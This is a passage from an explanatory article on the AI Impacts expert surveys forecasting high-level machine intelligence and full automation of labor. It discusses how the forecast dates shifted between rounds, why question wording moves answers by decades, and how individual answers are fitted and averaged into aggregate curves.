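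The 2024 round took unusually long to appear. In October 2025, Grace was still promising the results "soon". Portfolio reports that AI Impacts published them in September 2026 under the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The team had invited people who published at the six venues in 2023. The count of 1,580 excludes replies from people invited by mistake.

### The date and the wait

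Between 2016 and 2024, the median date moved 19 years earlier, from 2061 to 2042. The expected wait fell by 27 years, from 45 to 18, but eight of those years passed between the surveys.

When years pass and nobody builds the machine, a forecaster's median date should move later, as in the first section's example. How much later depends on the shape of the curve, so the 19 years left after subtracting eight for the passing of time don't measure the real change of opinion.

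Suppose a forecaster in 2016 thought HLMI was about equally likely to arrive in any given year, provided it had not already arrived, and put the median 45 years away, in 2061. If the only news by 2024 were that HLMI did not exist, this forecaster would again expect to wait 45 years, so the median would move to 2069. The actual survey's date, 2042, is 27 years earlier than that. A second forecaster, who in 2016 was nearly certain that HLMI would arrive within a few years of 2061, would have had no reason to change that date by 2024. The survey's date is 19 years earlier than this second forecast.

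The change in opinion is therefore between the two figures for most plausible curves, and closer to 27 for someone who was very unsure at first. A headline of "19 years sooner" probably understates how far published researchers' views moved.

### When did opinion change?

From 2016 to 2022, the median date moved by only one or two years. This fits a separate survey from late 2019, in which Zhang and colleagues found that the researchers they newly contacted held views about advanced AI similar to those of the 2016 respondents. The date then moved 12 or 13 years earlier in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and another 5 years earlier in the fourteen months between the 2023 and 2024 rounds.

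The expected wait shrank by more than a third from 2022 to 2023 and by a quarter from 2023 to 2024. The second drop was smaller in years, but the wait was already shorter by then, so in percentage terms the change slowed only moderately.

The 2022 respondents may already have been somewhat more optimistic about progress than the 2016 respondents, even though the two surveys' median dates were similar. Six years had passed without HLMI, which alone would have moved the median from 2061 to 2067 under the simple assumption in the previous example. The 2022 median was instead 2059 or 2060.

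Many researchers also felt that AI was speeding up long before the forecast dates moved. In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, 65% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their careers, and 11% said it had been faster in the first half. The survey's aggregate forecast still put the 50% point 45 years away.

Between 2016 and 2019, the forecast dates for several narrower milestones moved earlier, while the HLMI date stayed about the same. Between 2022 and 2023, both moved earlier. The science news website IFLScience quotes the paper on the 2023 survey as reporting that respondents expected 21 of 32 shorter-term milestones earlier than before. In the preprint of that paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that the aggregate forecasts gave at least a 50% chance of several milestones by 2028, including an AI system that builds a payment processing site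 on its own. Before 2022, researchers seem to have treated quick progress on particular tasks as weak evidence of progress toward general-purpose AI. By late 2023, more of them apparently thought it was relevant evidence, or had seen progress of a more general kind.

The obvious possible cause is the arrival of AI systems that could hold a conversation and attempt almost any written task. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and its successor model GPT-4 in March 2023, so the people who answered in the summer of 2022 had seen neither. AI Impacts, in its summary of the 2023 results, calls the time between the two rounds "an eventful fourteen months". The timing fits this explanation well, but it cannot show which of the year's events changed people's minds, or whether they reacted to the systems themselves or to the sudden public attention.

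There is also a less interesting candidate. The 2023 round was the first to include the four additional venues, and authors there might have expected HLMI sooner all along. Several facts count against this as the main explanation:

- Grace and colleagues, in the passage that IFLScience quotes, describe the two samples as "a similar participant pool".
- The move from 2047 to 2042 came after the expansion, when the list of venues stayed the same.
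- The shift in 2023 went with a well-known change in the technology, which would have been a remarkable coincidence if it had come only from the mailing list.

None of these rules out a smaller effect. The new venues may account for a year or two of the 2023 change, and the cleanest comparison in the series is between 2023 and 2024.

The much later date for full automation of labor (FAOL) also moved earlier, by 48 years between 2022 and 2023, so the wording of the target does not explain the shift either.

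However, the shift may be only partly due to researchers changing their minds. AI Impacts sends each survey to people who have published recently, rather than following a fixed group, and many newcomers have entered machine learning since 2016. Some of them may have joined because they expected rapid progress. The only group that anyone followed across surveys was the 49 people whom Zhang and colleagues recontacted in 2019. Their forecasts had moved in the opposite direction, but that was three years before ChatGPT.

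### What is the chance within a lifetime?

In their latest answers, published AI researchers as a group gave about a 50% chance that HLMI will be feasible by 2042. Someone who was 30 in December 2024 will be 48 that year, and someone who was 60 will be 78. By the aggregate forecast, most adults now alive have a better than even chance of living to see HLMI.

In 2016, the researchers' median estimate was a 50% chance of general-purpose AI within 45 years. By 2024, the median estimate was more than 50% within 20 years.

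To get rough percentages for other periods, we can use the simple curve from the first section, written in terms of the expected wait:

P(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

Here t is the number of years after the survey, and m is the number of years from the survey to the 50% date. The formula gives 50% after m years, 75% after 2m, and 87.5% after 3m. For the 2023 round, with m = 24, it gives 11% after four years, close to the aggregate forecast of 10% by 2027. The percentages below are estimates calculated from the median dates, using 2059 for the 2022 round.

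| Round | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 40 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 14% | 27% | 46% | 54% |
| 2022 | 17% | 31% | 53% | 61% |
| 2023 | 25% | 44% | 69% | 76% |
| 2024 | 32% | 54% | 79% | 85% |

The entries near 50% are the most reliable, because they lie close to a date the survey produced. The figures for 40 and 50 years in the last two rows are the least reliable and are probably too high. The formula describes one person with a steady opinion, but an aggregate forecast averages the forecasts of people who disagree, and their disagreement flattens the later part of the curve.

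A hypothetical example can show how large this effect may be. Suppose that half of the respondents in 2023 had a median wait of 10 years and the other half a median wait of 79 years, each following the simple curve. After 24 years, the first half would give an 81% chance and the second half 19%, so the average would be 50%, as in the real survey. After 40 years, the average would be 62%, compared with 69% in the table, and after 50 years it would be 66% instead of 76%. The average would rise more slowly because the first half would already be close to 100%, so almost all of any further increase would have to come from the second half.

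With this correction, the 2023 round suggests a chance of roughly two in three within 40 years and a little more within 50. The 2024 figures should be higher because the median date was earlier, but the median alone isn't enough to give a precise percentage. In both rounds, the aggregate chance within 40 or 50 years exceeded one half.

This answer assumes that science is not disrupted. It concerns what machines will be able to do, so a person could live to see HLMI without seeing machines take over most jobs. The answer also depends heavily on the question. In the same 2024 survey, the 50% date for the FAOL question was 2098, beyond the lifetime of nearly everyone who was an adult at the time.

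In 2016, AI Impacts asked researchers how likely it was that global technological progress would increase dramatically after HLMI existed. The median answers were 20% within two years and 80% within 30 years. If those answers still held for the respondents of 2024, a young adult who lived to see HLMI around the median date would probably live to see its larger effects too.

### How widely do individuals differ?

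An aggregate curve doesn't show whether the respondents agreed. The 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, for example, could have come from everyone giving 10%, or from a tenth of respondents being certain and the rest thinking it impossible.

The real respondents are spread between such extremes. AI Impacts graphed a sample of individual forecasts from 2023 as thin lines around the aggregate curve, and wrote in its summary that individuals "disagreed a lot". The aggregate forecast of 2047 is therefore a poor guide to what any one researcher thinks, since two typical authors at the same conference can give answers decades apart.

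The 2016 respondents were just as divided when Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that the argument for an "intelligence explosion" was broadly correct. This is the argument that AI capable of doing research would speed up the development of better AI in a rapid feedback loop.

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% |
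| Likely (61–80%) | 17% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% |

No answer was chosen by much more than a quarter of the respondents, and more than a third chose one of the two ends of the scale. This disagreement probably also affects the dates they gave. Somebody who accepts the argument has a reason to think the last steps toward HLMI could go quickly, because AI would do part of the work, while somebody who rejects it has to imagine people solving the remaining problems one at a time.

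Opinions about the consequences vary just as widely. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked for the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. For the general version of the question, Portfolio gives a median of 10% and an average of 18.3%. The average is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Across all three versions of the question, which 1,489 people answered, 26% gave a chance of at least 25%, while nearly half gave less than 10%.

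The spread in answers reflects both disagreement between respondents and many respondents' own uncertainty. In the 2023 round, 68% thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, yet 48% of this group gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Of those who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. The aggregate HLMI curve is probably flat for the same two reasons, since some confident respondents contradict one another and others each consider a wide range of dates possible.

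If all researchers were equally unsure, consulting a different one would make little difference, and only new evidence about AI could narrow the range of plausible dates. If confident researchers disagree, some of them must be badly wrong, and it would be worth finding out which. A policymaker who asks a single prominent researcher when HLMI will arrive gets one forecast, and can't tell from that conversation how it compares with the others.

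Researchers also disagree about how quickly AI should develop, even though they share a belief that HLMI is getting closer. When asked in 2024 which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. The share who wanted a much slower pace had grown from 5% to 9%.

### How old are the latest answers?

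As of October 2026, the newest ESPAI answers date from December 2024, though AI Impacts published them only in September 2026. Anyone who still cites 2047 as the experts' current date is relying on answers from October 2023.

The median date moved slowly between 2016 and 2022, but it then moved by 12 or 13 years in one fourteen-month interval and by 5 in the next. More than fourteen months have now passed since the latest survey, in December 2024. The published researchers who answered it forecast 2042, and they could not take into account any AI system released in 2025 or 2026. Without later answers, we cannot tell from the series whether the date has moved again.

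## Why do small changes in the question move the date by decades?

ESPAI contains two experiments in which AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to different versions of a question. A large difference between the groups' answers therefore almost certainly comes from the versions, not the people. One experiment asks some respondents about HLMI and others about full automation of labor (FAOL). The other keeps the target the same but asks some respondents for years and others for probabilities.

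### Tasks or occupations

| Round | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of FAOL by | Gap | FAOL wait as a multiple of HLMI wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 or 2138 | 75 or 77 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 |

Grace and colleagues have given two FAOL dates for the 2016 round. They first reported a wait of 122 years, which ends in 2138, but in 2025 they gave the date as 2136.

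Machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, so the FAOL date should be no later than the HLMI date. But in every round it was at least 56 years later. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recalculated the 2023 curves with the original method. One random group of researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, while another gave FAOL only a 20% chance by 2051.

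The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks what respondents think the decades between the HLMI and FAOL dates would look like. Taken together, the dates imply that AI will do everything better than people, including AI research, several generations before it can do every job. But AI Impacts asked some people about HLMI and others about FAOL, so no respondent gave both dates or had to reconcile them.

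Since 2022, the gap has narrowed from 104 years to 56 because both waits shrank. The FAOL wait is now a slightly larger multiple of the HLMI wait, so the narrower gap doesn't show that the answers have become more consistent.

The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the 2023 gap as an effect of wording, but it misquotes the definition of HLMI. It uses Müller and Bostrom's older definition, a machine that can do most professions as well as a typical human. Under that definition, a long wait between "most professions" and "all occupations" would not be surprising. The gap is puzzling because ESPAI's HLMI already covers every task.

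### What did the two groups read?

The definitions of HLMI and FAOL are similar. Both require machines to do the work better and more cheaply than people, though HLMI concerns "every task" and FAOL "any occupation". The FAOL definition even calls the occupation a "task". In the 2023 round, both groups read the same instructions about feasibility and work in which being human is an advantage.

The questions differed in two other ways. Only the HLMI group, 1,714 people in 2023, read the instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. And only the FAOL group, 774 people, had to think about particular jobs before they reached the question about all occupations. They first forecast when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Then they thought of an existing occupation they expected to be among the last to become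 automatable, and forecast a date for that too.

### What could explain the gap?

One technical explanation fails at once. The published dates come from fitted and averaged curves, so the gap could in principle be an accident of the fitting. But it also appears in the numbers that respondents typed in. Adamczewski gives the median answers from October 2023:

| What respondents filled in | HLMI | FAOL |
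|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | Not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 10% |

The gap also appears in different parts of the research community. In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave 30 years for HLMI and 104 for FAOL, while those from North American universities gave 74 and 169. The groups disagreed by 44 years about HLMI, but both put FAOL more than 70 years after it.

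The HLMI question told respondents to assume no major disruption, such as war or economic collapse. The FAOL question didn't, so its respondents should give later dates. By 2051, the HLMI curve stood slightly above 50% and the FAOL curve at 20%. If both groups had the same view of the technology, the FAOL group must have seen at least a 60% chance that some disaster would delay it past 2051, since 0.4 × 50% = 20%. AI Impacts didn't ask how likely such a disaster was, but 60% would be remarkably pessimistic, so the missing assumption probably explains a small part of the gap.

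Thinking about particular jobs first may lead respondents to give later dates. Someone who has just written that judges won't be automated for 150 years can't consistently give 50 years for all occupations. The HLMI group hadn't given such an answer, so they may have pictured typical tasks and overlooked the hardest ones, even though the definition says "every".

The 2016 answers about single jobs fit this explanation. For AI researcher, the median date was between 80 and 124 years away, depending on the region where respondents had studied. The full sample put HLMI, which includes every task in AI research, only 45 years away. The contradiction therefore appears even for a single demanding job that respondents know firsthand. The medians for truck drivers and retail salespeople were all between 10 and 21 years, so thinking about jobs doesn't always produce late dates. It seems to do so when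 the job is hard, and the FAOL group had to name the hardest job they could think of.

**Adoption and human preference.** The word "occupation" may have led respondents to consider licenses, unions and customers who want to deal with a person, despite the instruction about feasibility. If this were the main cause, though, they should have given later dates for jobs where people prefer a human. Instead, they expected machines to be able to replace salespeople early, although many shoppers like to be served by a person. They put AI researchers decades later, although hardly anyone cares whether a human wrote a machine-learning paper. Adoption may still have influenced answers about which jobs would be automated last, such as, perhaps, priest or politician.

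Grace and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions imply. Someone might think of a task as a short, well-defined piece of work, like reading an X-ray. A machine could then do each task in a hospital and still be unable to decide which one to do next, or notice that a patient is frightened. Someone who reads the question this way could reasonably date FAOL later than HLMI. The wording doesn't support this reading, because deciding what to do next is also a task that people are paid for, but respondents spend only about 15 minutes on the whole survey, so they may not notice this.

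Perhaps most researchers have no date in mind until somebody asks, and then construct one from whatever the question makes them think of. In 2023, only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. AI Impacts also asked about timing in a third way, by having respondents estimate how much of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they joined it. If progress continued at the same speed, their answers implied a median of 19 more years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL.

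But the FAOL answers look more like definite opinions than vague guesses. Adamczewski found that for the years 2080 and 2100, the individual FAOL curves formed one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. The HLMI curves didn't split so sharply in any year. Researchers may have interpreted the FAOL question differently, with some treating it as equivalent to HLMI and others as a standard that a single hard-to-automate occupation could block for centuries.

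Random assignment shows that the FAOL version as a whole produces later dates. It can't show how much of the delay comes from the word "occupation", the missing assumption or the earlier questions about jobs, because AI Impacts changed all three together. A better experiment would ask some people the FAOL question without the job questions, and others the HLMI question after the job questions. If the job questions cause the delay, the first group should give FAOL dates close to the usual HLMI dates, and the second group should give much later HLMI dates than usual.

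Asking the same people both questions and pointing out the conflict would also help. Those with no settled view would presumably move one date toward the other, while those who understood the two targets differently would defend the gap. For now, the questions about particular jobs seem the most likely main cause, but the evidence is indirect. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what accounts for the gap, and Portfolio reports the same statement from the 2024 round.

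### Years or probabilities

In the other experiment, half of the respondents are given fixed probabilities and answer with years, while the other half are given fixed years and answer with probabilities. Grace and colleagues found that which form people got affected their answers to every forecasting question in the 2016 round, and also affected answers in the pilot studies.

The fixed-years question produces later dates than the fixed-probabilities question. For HLMI in 2023, the fixed-probabilities half gave a 50% chance within 17 years, by 2040, and the fixed-years half gave the same chance within 34 years, by 2057. The headline date of 2047 comes from combining the two.

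The median answers for HLMI in the table above also differ by a factor of two. People who answered in years put a 10% chance of HLMI 5 years away and a 50% chance 20 years away, while those who answered in probabilities gave 10% for 10 years and 50% for 40 years. For FAOL the difference was smaller, at least for the 10% chance, which came after 40 years in one form of the question and 50 in the other.

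The pattern extends to single occupations and other milestones. Adamczewski gives the example of retail salespeople. Among respondents who answered in years, 85% said the chance of automation would reach 50% within 20 years. Among those who answered with probabilities, the median chance for 20 years was 50%, so about half thought automation less likely than that. This second group's median for 50 years was 90%, while at least 85% of the first group said the chance would reach 90% much sooner.

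### Do the numbers in the question pull the answers?

A possible cause is anchoring, in which people's estimates shift toward a number they have just seen. People who are first asked whether a river is longer than 500 kilometers tend to guess a shorter length than people who are first asked whether it is longer than 5,000, even if neither number is evidence of the river's length.

Grace and colleagues mention an extreme case in which the examples in a question may have anchored people's answers. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, college graduates estimated the risk that AI would cause an existential catastrophe. One group first saw the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and gave answers nearly a million times lower than another group's. The group that saw these odds also had to answer in the form "1 in X", so anchoring may not be the whole explanation.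 In the AI Impacts FAQ, Katja Grace says she knows of no other study with the same result.

Both of ESPAI's forms contain numbers that could act as anchors. In 2023, the fixed-years question about HLMI named 10, 20 and 40 years. The question about FAOL, and most of those about milestones, named 10, 20 and 50. If these periods pull people's dates toward them, the effect should depend on where the dates would otherwise have been:

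- For the salesperson, most people who chose their own years put the even chance within 20 years. A pull toward 50 years would make the dates later, which is what happened.
- For HLMI, people who chose their own years gave a median of 20, which is already the middle period in the question. A pull toward the middle would change nothing, but the other group's even chance came at 40.
- For FAOL, people who chose their own years gave a median of 70. A pull toward 10, 20 or 50 years should have made the dates earlier, but they were slightly later.

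The years in the question therefore don't explain the pattern well. The probabilities in the other form may explain it better. Asking for the 10%, 50% and 90% dates suggests that the machine will become almost certain at some point, and that only the date is in doubt. Some doubters resisted this suggestion by writing in enormous numbers, which raised the mean answer for a 90% chance of FAOL to about a million years, although the median was 100 years. A doubter who gets the fixed-years form can write 0%, as at least half of the respondents did for FAOL within 10 years.

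This account fits all three cases, but it is easy to fit an explanation to results that are already known. AI Impacts could test it by randomly assigning the numbers in the question. Some respondents would give probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years, and others for 25, 50 and 100. Similarly, some would give dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and others for 1%, 5% and 20%. If changing the numbers shifts the implied curve, they are acting as anchors.

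Even if anchoring were proven, we still wouldn't know which form of the question gives answers closer to the truth. Forecasting researchers had documented differences between the two forms before ESPAI began, but Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in that literature on which one leads to more accurate forecasts.

### How far off could a single date be?

The two experiments together give four versions of what is arguably one question. For October 2023, the median chance that machines will be able to do all human work within 20 years was:

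- 50% when the question was about tasks and people wrote in years
- 30% when it was about tasks and people wrote in probabilities
- less than 10% when it was about occupations and people wrote in years
- 2% when it was about occupations and people wrote in probabilities

A reader who sees only one of these figures cannot know that another version of the question would have turned an even chance into a remote one. For HLMI alone, the form of the question moves the 2023 date from 2040 to 2057, which implies an error of about ten years in either direction from the form alone, even for someone who fully accepts the HLMI wording. For the broader idea of machines that can do everything people do for a living, the error is at least several decades, nearly all of it later than the HLMI date.

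The published confidence intervals don't include error caused by the question's wording. The band that Grace and colleagues draw around each curve shows how far the curve might move with a different random sample of respondents. It was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people took part. More respondents help cancel out mistakes that differ from person to person, but not a mistake that the wording causes in nearly everyone.

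Comparisons between rounds are safer than single dates, because each round mixes the same versions of the question. Both the HLMI and the FAOL date moved earlier from 2022 to 2023. Grace and colleagues tested both shifts among the respondents who gave years, and found that chance alone would rarely produce changes so large. In 2023, even the HLMI version with the later date gave a wait of 34 years, shorter than the 37 years from both versions combined in 2022.

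The comparison is less secure for the six years before that, from 2016 to 2022. The HLMI date moved one year earlier while the FAOL date moved 28 years later, so researchers appear to have become either slightly more or much less confident in AI, depending on the question used.

Grace and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They write that if seemingly unimportant changes in wording change the answers a lot, even the combined answer to any one question is probably not an accurate guide. The first limitation Grace lists in the survey's FAQ is that experts' predictions are "inconsistent and unreliable". She recommends dealing with this by asking similar questions in several ways and reporting the differences. The team had already tested the wording by having people think aloud as they took the survey. When the early rounds still showed large effects, the team kept all the versions in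 later rounds. Each person gets only one of the two forms throughout, to avoid confusion.

The inconsistency is a weak reason to think ESPAI worse than other surveys, because ESPAI revealed it by asking the question in several ways. Müller and Bostrom used only the fixed-probabilities form, which gives the earlier dates in ESPAI, so their results could not have revealed this kind of bias. But asking in several ways only measures the problem without showing which answer to believe, and it helps readers only if they see the different answers.

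Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 results. Six gave only the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), one also gave the date for full automation of labor (FAOL), and the other 13 gave neither. He recommends publishing a single headline figure that combines the two questions, because readers given two dates will tend to pick the one that suits them.

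## How do thousands of answers become one date?

In October 2023, 1,714 researchers answered ESPAI's question about HLMI, each giving three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three pairs, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%, which was 2047. They used the same procedure to get the dates for FAOL and the narrower milestones.

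The team couldn't average the answers directly, because half of the sample had answered in years, such as "20 years", and the other half in probabilities for fixed periods, such as "30%". Instead, the team turned each person's answers into a curve that gives a probability for every year. It could then average everybody's probabilities for 2030, then for 2031, and so on.

### Fitting a curve to three answers

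The curves come from the gamma family. The chance that the machine exists within t years of the survey is

F(t) = 1/(Γ(k) θ^k) × ∫₀ᵗ x^(k−1) e^(−x/θ) dx

The scale θ stretches the curve along the time axis, and the shape k determines how it starts. Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve end at 100%. With k = 1, the formula becomes 1 − e^(−t/θ), the simple curve used in earlier sections. With k above 1, the curve stays almost flat at first and climbs later.

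If a respondent's three pairs are (t₁, p₁), (t₂, p₂) and (t₃, p₃), the computer looks for the k and θ that minimize

E = (p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

For the person in the first section, who answered 2030, 2045 and 2090, the curve with k = 1 and θ = 27.4 is within 3.6 percentage points of all three answers, and E is about 0.0013. A k slightly above 1 makes E a little smaller.

A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can match two answers exactly but usually not three. Adamczewski found that when it cannot match all three, minimizing E tends to produce a curve that passes through two of them and badly misses the 10% or the 90% answer. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. In E, this is a miss of about 10 points, the same as fitting 60% to an answer of 50%. But it cuts the chance that the machine would still not exist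 after 150 years from one in ten to about one in 5,000.

Adamczewski therefore prefers another measure of error, the log loss:

L = −Σ [pᵢ ln F(tᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) ln(1 − F(tᵢ))]

Relative to a perfect fit, the log loss penalizes a curve that turns an answer of 90% into 99.98% about 26 times as heavily as one that turns 50% into 60%. Adamczewski informally estimates that the original measure gives extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the data. Yet switching to the log loss hardly changes the averaged curve. This may be because most of the original fits were acceptable, though he says he doesn't fully understand it.

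### What three points leave open

Someone who gives a 90% chance by 2090 leaves a 10% chance that the technology arrives later or never, without saying how to divide that 10%. The gamma formula spreads it over the following decades, but another formula could fit the same three answers just as well and spread it over a thousand years.

Early dates have the same problem. The 2023 survey's 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 covers only four years, but the shortest period in the fixed-years question was ten. The half of respondents who were asked that question therefore never gave a probability for a date close to 2027, so their probabilities for that year were calculated with the formula.

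Extrapolation matters even more for FAOL. Suppose one person gave the three median answers of the fixed-years half (0%, 2% and 10%), and compare two gamma curves:

| Curve | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years | 50% chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1, θ = 475 | 2% | 4% | 10% | 329 years |
| k = 2, θ = 94 | 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 158 years |

The fitting procedure would select the curve with k = 2 because it is closer to the answers. But the two curves differ by at most about two percentage points at the periods on the form, which is less than many people's rounding, even though their 50% dates are 171 years apart.

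At least 15% of respondents in the fixed-years half gave FAOL a 0% chance within 50 years. Any curve that stays near zero until the 2070s fits these answers, whether it starts rising in 2080 or in 5000.

The published 50% date for FAOL, 2116, was 93 years after the survey, well beyond the last period considered by anyone who answered in probabilities. The HLMI date was only 24 years after the survey, between the 20 and 40 years on the form, so it depends much less on the formula for the curve.

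### Averaging five people

An example with five invented respondents shows what averaging does. Each has the simple curve

F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

where m is that person's median in years. This is the gamma curve with k = 1 and θ = m/ln 2. The five medians are 10, 40, 50, 300 and 400 years.

| Respondent's median | Chance within 5.5 years | Chance within 50 years | Chance within 65 years |
|---|---|---|---|
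| 10 years | 32% | 97% | 99% |
| 40 years | 9% | 58% | 68% |
| 50 years | 7% | 50% | 59% |
| 300 years | 1% | 11% | 14% |
| 400 years | 1% | 8% | 11% |
| Average of the five | 10% | 45% | 50% |

The middle respondent gives an even chance within 50 years, but the average probability reaches 50% only at about 65 years. At 50 years, the two skeptics each give a probability of about 10%, while the two most optimistic respondents give 97% and 58%. The skeptics lower the average more than the optimists raise it, so it is still 45%.

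With other respondents, the shift could go the other way. If the medians were 2, 5, 50, 60 and 70 years, the middle one would still be 50, but the average probability would reach one half after about 18 years.

The average probability also reaches 10% sooner than the middle respondent's, after about 5.5 years instead of 7.6. In the first few years, nearly everyone's probability is close to zero and can't go below it, so skeptics can't offset an optimist. At 5.5 years, the person with a median of 10 years accounts for almost two thirds of the group's total probability. An early 10% date can therefore come mostly from a minority who expect the machine soon.

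At the late end, averaging has the opposite effect and makes the date later. The middle respondent's forecast reaches 90% after 166 years, but the average forecast takes nearly 700 because it can't reach 90% until the two skeptics' probabilities rise enough.

The real answers are similarly spread out. According to Adamczewski's figures, among those who answered the 2023 HLMI question in years, at least 15% said the chance of HLMI would reach 50% within 7 years, and at least 15% said that would take 50 years or more.

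An averaged curve gives the same probability as picking one respondent at random and fully trusting their forecast. Averaging is reasonable if you think some respondents understand the subject but you cannot tell which.

### "Never" and thousands of years

A single very large answer can distort an average of the years, though averaging would be simpler, because answers can't be below zero but have no upper limit. In the 2023 answers, the mean wait until a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, while the median was 20.

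Answers of "never" make this worse. In 2022, Grace and colleagues replaced them with the largest number of years anyone else had given, and in 2023 with 100 million years. The mean of the medians in the five-person example is 160 years, but it would be about 20 million if the person who wrote 400 had written "never" and the team had entered 100 million.

When the team averages probabilities instead, the same change moves the 50% date only from 65 to 73 years. The respondent's chance within 65 years falls from 11% to almost zero and can't fall much further. Writing 5,000 years would therefore have nearly the same effect as writing "never", which is why Grace and colleagues could report that their results didn't depend on the number they chose.

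The choice still affects the far end of the curve. If one person in five thinks the machine is impossible, the average can never rise above 80%. Entering 100 million years instead lets the average pass 80%, but only at dates too distant to be meaningful.

Very large answers also complicate tests of whether opinion changed between rounds. Grace and colleagues used Yuen's test, which trims the largest and smallest answers from each group before comparing the means.

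### What happens when someone makes other choices?

AI Impacts published Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 answers in December 2024. He changed several steps of the procedure to see which affect the result.

He first replaced the gamma family with flexible curves that pass exactly through all three answers, then tried two other standard families, the Weibull and the generalized gamma. Each alternative barely moved the averaged curve. The choice of formula therefore matters little for the group's curve as a whole, though the tails of individual curves may be guesswork.

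Taking the median instead of the mean made a large difference. For each year, Adamczewski lined up everyone's probabilities and took the middle one. In the five-person example, this gives the middle respondent's curve, which is below the mean for the first 33 years and above it afterward. He found the same crossing for HLMI, FAOL and all four occupations he plotted. In each case the median curve is steeper, which makes the group look more certain about the timing.

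When respondents split into two camps of nearly equal size, a few changed answers can move the median a long way. Suppose 49% of respondents are sure the machine will exist by a certain year and 51% are sure it won't. The median probability is close to 0%. If two in a hundred respondents switch from no to yes, the median rises to nearly 100%, while the mean rises only from 49% to 51%. The FAOL answers for 2080 and 2100 are close to this case.

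He also considered the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to answers near 0% or 100%. If two people answer 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If the lower answer drops to 0.1%, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%. The method fails on the ESPAI data because a single answer of exactly 0% makes the combined result 0%. Capping the extreme answers avoids this, but the result then depends heavily on the cap. For these data, treating every answer below 10% as 10% and every answer above 90% as 90% gives about the same result as the ordinary mean.

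Like the original team, Adamczewski combined the answers given in years with those given in probabilities, although for HLMI the two forms gave waits of 17 and 34 years. The combined wait is 24 years rather than the simple average of 25.5, because the team averages probabilities, not dates. He argues that anyone who accepts this step should not object to combining HLMI with FAOL, since those are also two ways of asking about nearly the same thing.

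His last change was to pool the answers to those two questions. More people had answered the HLMI question, so he drew repeatedly from the FAOL answers until both questions counted equally.

| Curve for the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

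The FAOL date of 2110 is Adamczewski's recalculation, six years earlier than the published 2116.

Pooling the two questions accounts for most of the move from 2047 to 2073. When Adamczewski kept them separate and made only his other changes, the 50% dates stayed very close to the published ones.

Averaging the two original curves can't produce the table's 80% date of 2103. The average of two curves always lies between them, so it would reach 80% between 2110 and 2843. The curve family had little effect, so the earlier date must come from taking the median. The median also delays the early part of the pooled curve, which reaches 20% only in 2048, while the average of the two original curves is already about 35% by 2051.

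As a result, the pooled curve takes 55 years to rise from 20% to 80%, compared with 79 for the original HLMI curve. The range narrowed even though Adamczewski added a group of people with very different answers, so a narrower range doesn't mean that respondents agree. He therefore recommends shading the middle half of individual answers around the curve. That half runs from a 1% to a 60% chance of automation by 2048, and from 25% to 100% by 2103.

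For a short headline, he suggests saying that surveyed experts think it unlikely (20%) that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, but probable (80%) by 2103. He advises against quoting the 50% year alone. Two dates are more informative than one because they show that the experts are unsure.

The particular dates are harder to defend. Adamczewski reports moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement and very low confidence in the median. He chose the median for convenience, because it gives the same curve whether he takes the middle probability for each year or the middle year for each probability. Pooling also assumes that the HLMI and FAOL answers are equally good. If the questions about particular jobs push FAOL dates too late, or if the HLMI group overlooked the hardest tasks, half of the pooled answers are misleading and 2073 falls between a better estimate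 and a worse one.

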